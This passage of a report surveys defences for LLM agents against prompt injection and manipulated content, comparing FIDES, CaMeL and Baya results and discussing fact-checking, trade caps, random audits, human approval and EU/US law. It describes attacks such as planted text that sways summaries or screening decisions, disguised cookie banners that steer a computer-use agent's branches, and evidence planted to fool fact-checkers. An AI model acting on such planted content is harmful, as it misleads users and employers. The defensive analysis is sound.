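Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the same benchmark for teams of agents and used a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, to measure how much protection reduced the number of tasks completed. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, which writes its program before it visits a website. The table compares each design with an unprotected agent (unprotected → protected).

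| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES with GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL in each agent, average of five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL, same five models | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 points fewer |
| Baya, average of three models | 16.2% → 0.0% | 67% → 78% |

The FIDES percentages are averages across the four kinds of software. Without policy checks, FIDES let through 21 attacks, so hiding the data was not enough. Some of the lost tasks were ones it should refuse. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker with access to the file would want.

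GPT-4o is an old model, and stronger models lose less performance under these restrictions. CaMeL lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 by an average of 13.4 points, compared with 21.6 for all five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered those two models' scores by less than one additional point. However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general immunity, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model.

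Baya completed more tasks than an ordinary agent that had the same documentation of each website's functions, so a fixed plan doesn't have to make an agent less useful. But Baya took an average of 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent. The researchers also had to describe every site's functions by hand, which would be a lot of work for an agent meant to shop anywhere on the web.

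### When the content is the answer

A fixed plan stops unauthorised actions, but an authorised action may still serve an attacker. Chow and colleagues call this outcome manipulation and exclude it from Baya's guarantees. Their example is a seller whose text persuades the agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the product the user asked for. The agent breaks no rule, because the user requested a purchase and the program includes one.

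Summaries have the same weakness. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. In the job-applicant example, planted text could make the summary describe one applicant as far stronger than the rest, and that false summary would reach Julie by the approved route.

The main threat to a system that screens applicants is that an applicant's material will change the answer itself. FIDES can let a yes or no through because one bit is too small to hold a command. But "Should we invite this applicant?" is a yes-or-no question, so an applicant who controls that bit can get invited. A score from 1 to 10 holds at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which is also enough to change the outcome. In the formula d = g(m(e(x))), these designs protect the rule g and restrict the actions that can follow, but the model m still has to interpret whatever the applicant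 submitted. FIDES could exclude all untrusted content from its output, as Costa and colleagues suggest for stricter settings, but a screening system has to base its output on what applicants write.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are vulnerable in another way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for these agents. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program with about 40 branches for situations that might arise, such as closing a cookie banner if one appears. When the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, the agent followed one of these legitimate branches, clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped some of the fake banners, but neither that nor a second model stopped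 an attack that altered the advertisement's pixels.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this adaptation kept 57% of the undefended agent's performance when given five attempts at each task, but only 28% when given one. The CaMeL version used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A FIDES version used almost 30 times as many because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step.

### Fact-checking by the agent

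In an October 2025 paper, Schlichtkrull argues that agents should check outside claims before acting on them, since many decisions depend on such claims. He proposes borrowing methods from automated fact-checking. The agent would pick the claims worth checking, search for evidence, assess the sources, decide what to believe, and explain its decision to the user. It could start with a database of existing fact-checks, because false claims often recur.

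Schlichtkrull tested part of this idea on 19 models using his 60 imaginary research tasks. For each misleading document, he wrote a sentence that refuted it and a short critical assessment of its source.

| Information given to the model | Misleading documents passed on to the user |
|---|---|
| Document only | 88.6% |
| Document and refutation | 39.0% |
| Document and source warning | 15.0% |
| Document and both | 4.7% |

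These averages show that models usually accept a correction when they receive one. Schlichtkrull wrote the correction himself, so the results don't tell us whether software could produce it. Based on a 2024 evaluation, he puts the best fact-checking systems at 60% to 65% correct on real-world claims. The results also cover only misleading documents, so a model that rejected everything with a warning attached would get a perfect score, even if it rejected accurate reports too.

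A check also needs evidence that the attacker didn't supply. Schlichtkrull points out that misleading documents from different sources tend to cluster, and that attackers can plant material where a fact-checking system will look for evidence. A search for the made-up Python library, for example, would probably lead back to the attacker's page.

The models passed on 99.5% of the fake charity appeals, the highest rate of any category. Such appeals are hard to check in time because donations usually peak right after a disaster, before there is much reliable information about who is collecting them.

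A trading agent has even less time. In the earlier example, a report has a 20% chance of being true. The shares fall by 6.5% if it's true, and an agent that sold loses 1% if it's false, so selling at once gains 0.5% on average.

Now suppose the agent waits for a fact-checker that is right 65% of the time, for true and false reports alike, and sells only if the checker accepts the report. If the share price has already completed a fraction f of its fall by then, the average gain is

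0.2 × 0.65 × 6.5% × (1 − f) − 0.8 × 0.35 × 1% = 0.845% × (1 − f) − 0.28%.

An instant check (f = 0) would gain 0.57%, which is hardly better than selling without one. If the price completes more than 8% of its fall during the check, the agent does better to sell at once. With a perfect checker, that limit would rise to about 62%. Fact-checking therefore suits slow decisions, such as loan approvals that can wait a day for a reliable answer, much better than fast ones, at least at its current accuracy.

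Each check also costs money because it needs extra searches and model calls. Schlichtkrull would reduce this cost by skipping low-stakes claims, but an attacker could then avoid checks by keeping each request small, like the $3 fee for the Python library.

### Caps, thresholds and delays

A limit on the decision works even if the agent believes the false report. In Wang and Saxena's replay of two months of trading, each planted item led the agent to commit about $16,000. If one false report induced 1,000 such agents to trade, they would move $16 million. Capping each agent's trades on unconfirmed reports at $2,000 would reduce that to $2 million.

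The cap has to cover more than a single post. Otherwise an attacker could publish eight versions of the story and get each agent back to $16,000. A daily limit on all unconfirmed news about one company would prevent that. Payments also need a limit on total spending, because a limit on each purchase doesn't stop a large number of $3 fees.

Caps also apply when the news is true. An agent that owns $16,000 of shares would save $1,040 by selling them all before a 6.5% fall, but only $130 if it could sell just $2,000 worth. If a false report led it to sell all the shares at 5% below their value, it would lose $800, or $100 with the cap. The cap limits the worst case and reduces the combined selling that can cause a crash, but it doesn't improve the agent's judgement, since it divides gains and losses alike by eight.

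A threshold sets how likely a report has to be before the agent acts. If p is the probability that the report is true, L the loss the agent avoids by selling on a true report, and c the cost of selling on a false one, selling is worthwhile when pL > (1 − p)c, or

p > c / (c + L).

With L at 6.5% and c at 1%, the agent should sell if the report has more than a 13% chance of being true. If hundreds of other agents are selling and c rises to 5%, the threshold goes up to 43%. A developer could combine the two limits by allowing trades of up to $2,000 on unconfirmed news and larger ones only after an independent source confirms it.

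A delay gives that confirmation time to arrive. A five-minute delay would have outlasted the three-minute fall after the 2013 White House hoax, but not the 16-minute fall after the Emulex press release. If every agent waits exactly five minutes, though, they may all sell at once when the delay ends. Random delays would spread the trades out. Similarly, giving each agent its own trading interval made crashes rarer in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

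An employer can limit how much a cover letter affects an applicant's score. If the letter counts for at most 10 points out of 100, its wording can't move the score by more than 10 points, whether it is honest, exaggerated or written to sway the model. The limit also reduces the credit an applicant can get for an unusually informative letter. It works only if ordinary code adds up the points, because a model that reads the letter together with everything else could let the praise affect the other 90 points.

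Some limits cap how often a system can take an action. Maloyan and Namiot's gate, for example, lets an agent read the owner's contacts up to ten times in 24 hours by default. A content moderation system could hide a reported post for a few hours and leave permanent removal to a slower process, so that someone can undo the damage from a false report.

### Random audits and fixed false-positive rates

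When a company reviews only suspicious cases, attackers can try to look ordinary. They can't do that with a random audit. If reviewers check a randomly chosen share q of all decisions and recognise manipulation when they see it, the chance of catching at least one of m manipulated cases is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If q is 2%, an applicant who cheats once has a 2% chance of getting caught. A company that sells résumé optimisation and manipulates 100 applications has an 87% chance of having at least one discovered. Audits therefore deter organised manipulation better than they deter individuals, unless the penalty for one offence is severe.

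Random audits also show how much a detector misses. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen résumés that the detector passed and find no manipulation, the true rate among such résumés is probably below 1%. If the rate were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance that a sample of that size contained no manipulated résumés.

Two detectors can be compared fairly only at the same false-positive rate. Suppose an employer receives 9,900 honest applications and has time to investigate 99 false alarms, or 1% of them. It should run each detector on résumés it knows to be honest, set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of them, and then compare how many manipulated résumés each one catches. Without that step, DataSentinel would look far better than PromptArmor on the hireEZ résumés, even though it flags most of the honest applicants.

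The sample of honest résumés needs to be large. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest résumés will usually flag between 4 and 16 in a sample of 1,000, so even a sample that size gives only a rough estimate of the rate. A threshold set on one kind of text may also not work on another, as happened with the filter in the GEO benchmark. The manipulated résumés in the test should include some that an attacker has adapted to evade the detector.

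### What human reviewers catch

Most companies that sell agents leave risky decisions to the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working and 16 let users restrict what it can access. None used trust labels like those in FIDES. The researchers take this as a sign that human judgement is more reliable than the automated alternatives, but the evidence is weak because approval prompts are also much easier to build.

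They criticize how approval works in practice. One request to restructure software can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and users get into the habit of clicking "OK". Choosing "always allow" stops the interruptions but also removes the protection.

Trust labels can reduce how often a system asks users for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and tries to avoid steps that need approval. On AgentDojo it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. However, a user who vouches for a malicious email authorises everything in it. The tests involved no attacks and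 assumed that people would approve the right actions, so they measured how often users were interrupted but not how often they made mistakes.

People seem to catch manipulation when they can see something that the model missed or left out. The Connecticut judge noticed odd white space because he read the motion on paper. Anyone who looked at the altered photo of a $50 watch would still have seen a cheap watch. But people can also draw the wrong conclusion from what they see. A NeurIPS reviewer found text that the organisers had hidden and blamed the authors for it.

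Reviewers do much worse when they have only the same persuasive text as the model, because even experts can't reliably recognise deception from the wording. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary is even worse off, because the summary may leave out whatever would have raised suspicion. In the health-check scenario, the owner would see that the agent wanted to schedule a job, but not that the job's web address came from a stranger's email.

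Schlichtkrull cites one study that found people rely too much on AI decisions, and another that found explanations reduced this as long as they were easy to understand. But if false evidence has misled the model, a clear explanation may repeat that evidence. A recruiter who reads the original résumé before seeing the model's score forms an independent opinion, although this uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. Controlled tests of reviewers who face manipulated evidence would show whether reading first is worth the extra time. Wang and colleagues examined 59 papers on agent security and found little discussion of the limits of the people who have to approve actions.

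Reviewing the plan has limits too. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends that an expert approve an agent's plan before it runs, but warns that a flawed plan will lead to a wrong result even if someone supervises every step. A sensible plan, such as "buy the highest-rated headphones under $200", can also lead to the wrong choice if the ratings are fake.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes (the article names adversarial examples). Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such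 a system be able to override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

The high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act include filtering job applications, grading students and assessing creditworthiness, but not share trading or product ranking. The duties for these high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postpones them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

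Article 15 clearly covers an altered image, and probably a hidden instruction. It's less clear whether it covers a false job on a résumé, because the applicant has permission to submit the résumé and the lie doesn't exploit a technical flaw.

For false financial news, the law mainly targets the person who spreads it. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines market manipulation to include spreading information that is likely to give false or misleading signals about a financial instrument's supply, demand or price, if the person knew or should have known that the information was false or misleading. In the US, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of material facts in connection with buying or selling securities. Courts require proof that the person acted intentionally or, in most courts, recklessly. Neither rule distinguishes between deceiving a person and deceiving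 software.

Article 17 of the EU's MiFID II directive requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems with appropriate trading thresholds and limits. This duty doesn't apply directly to a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account, because the customer isn't an investment firm. In the US, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Those limits protect against orders that a customer can't pay for, so a $16,000 order based on a false report would normally pass if the money was in the account.
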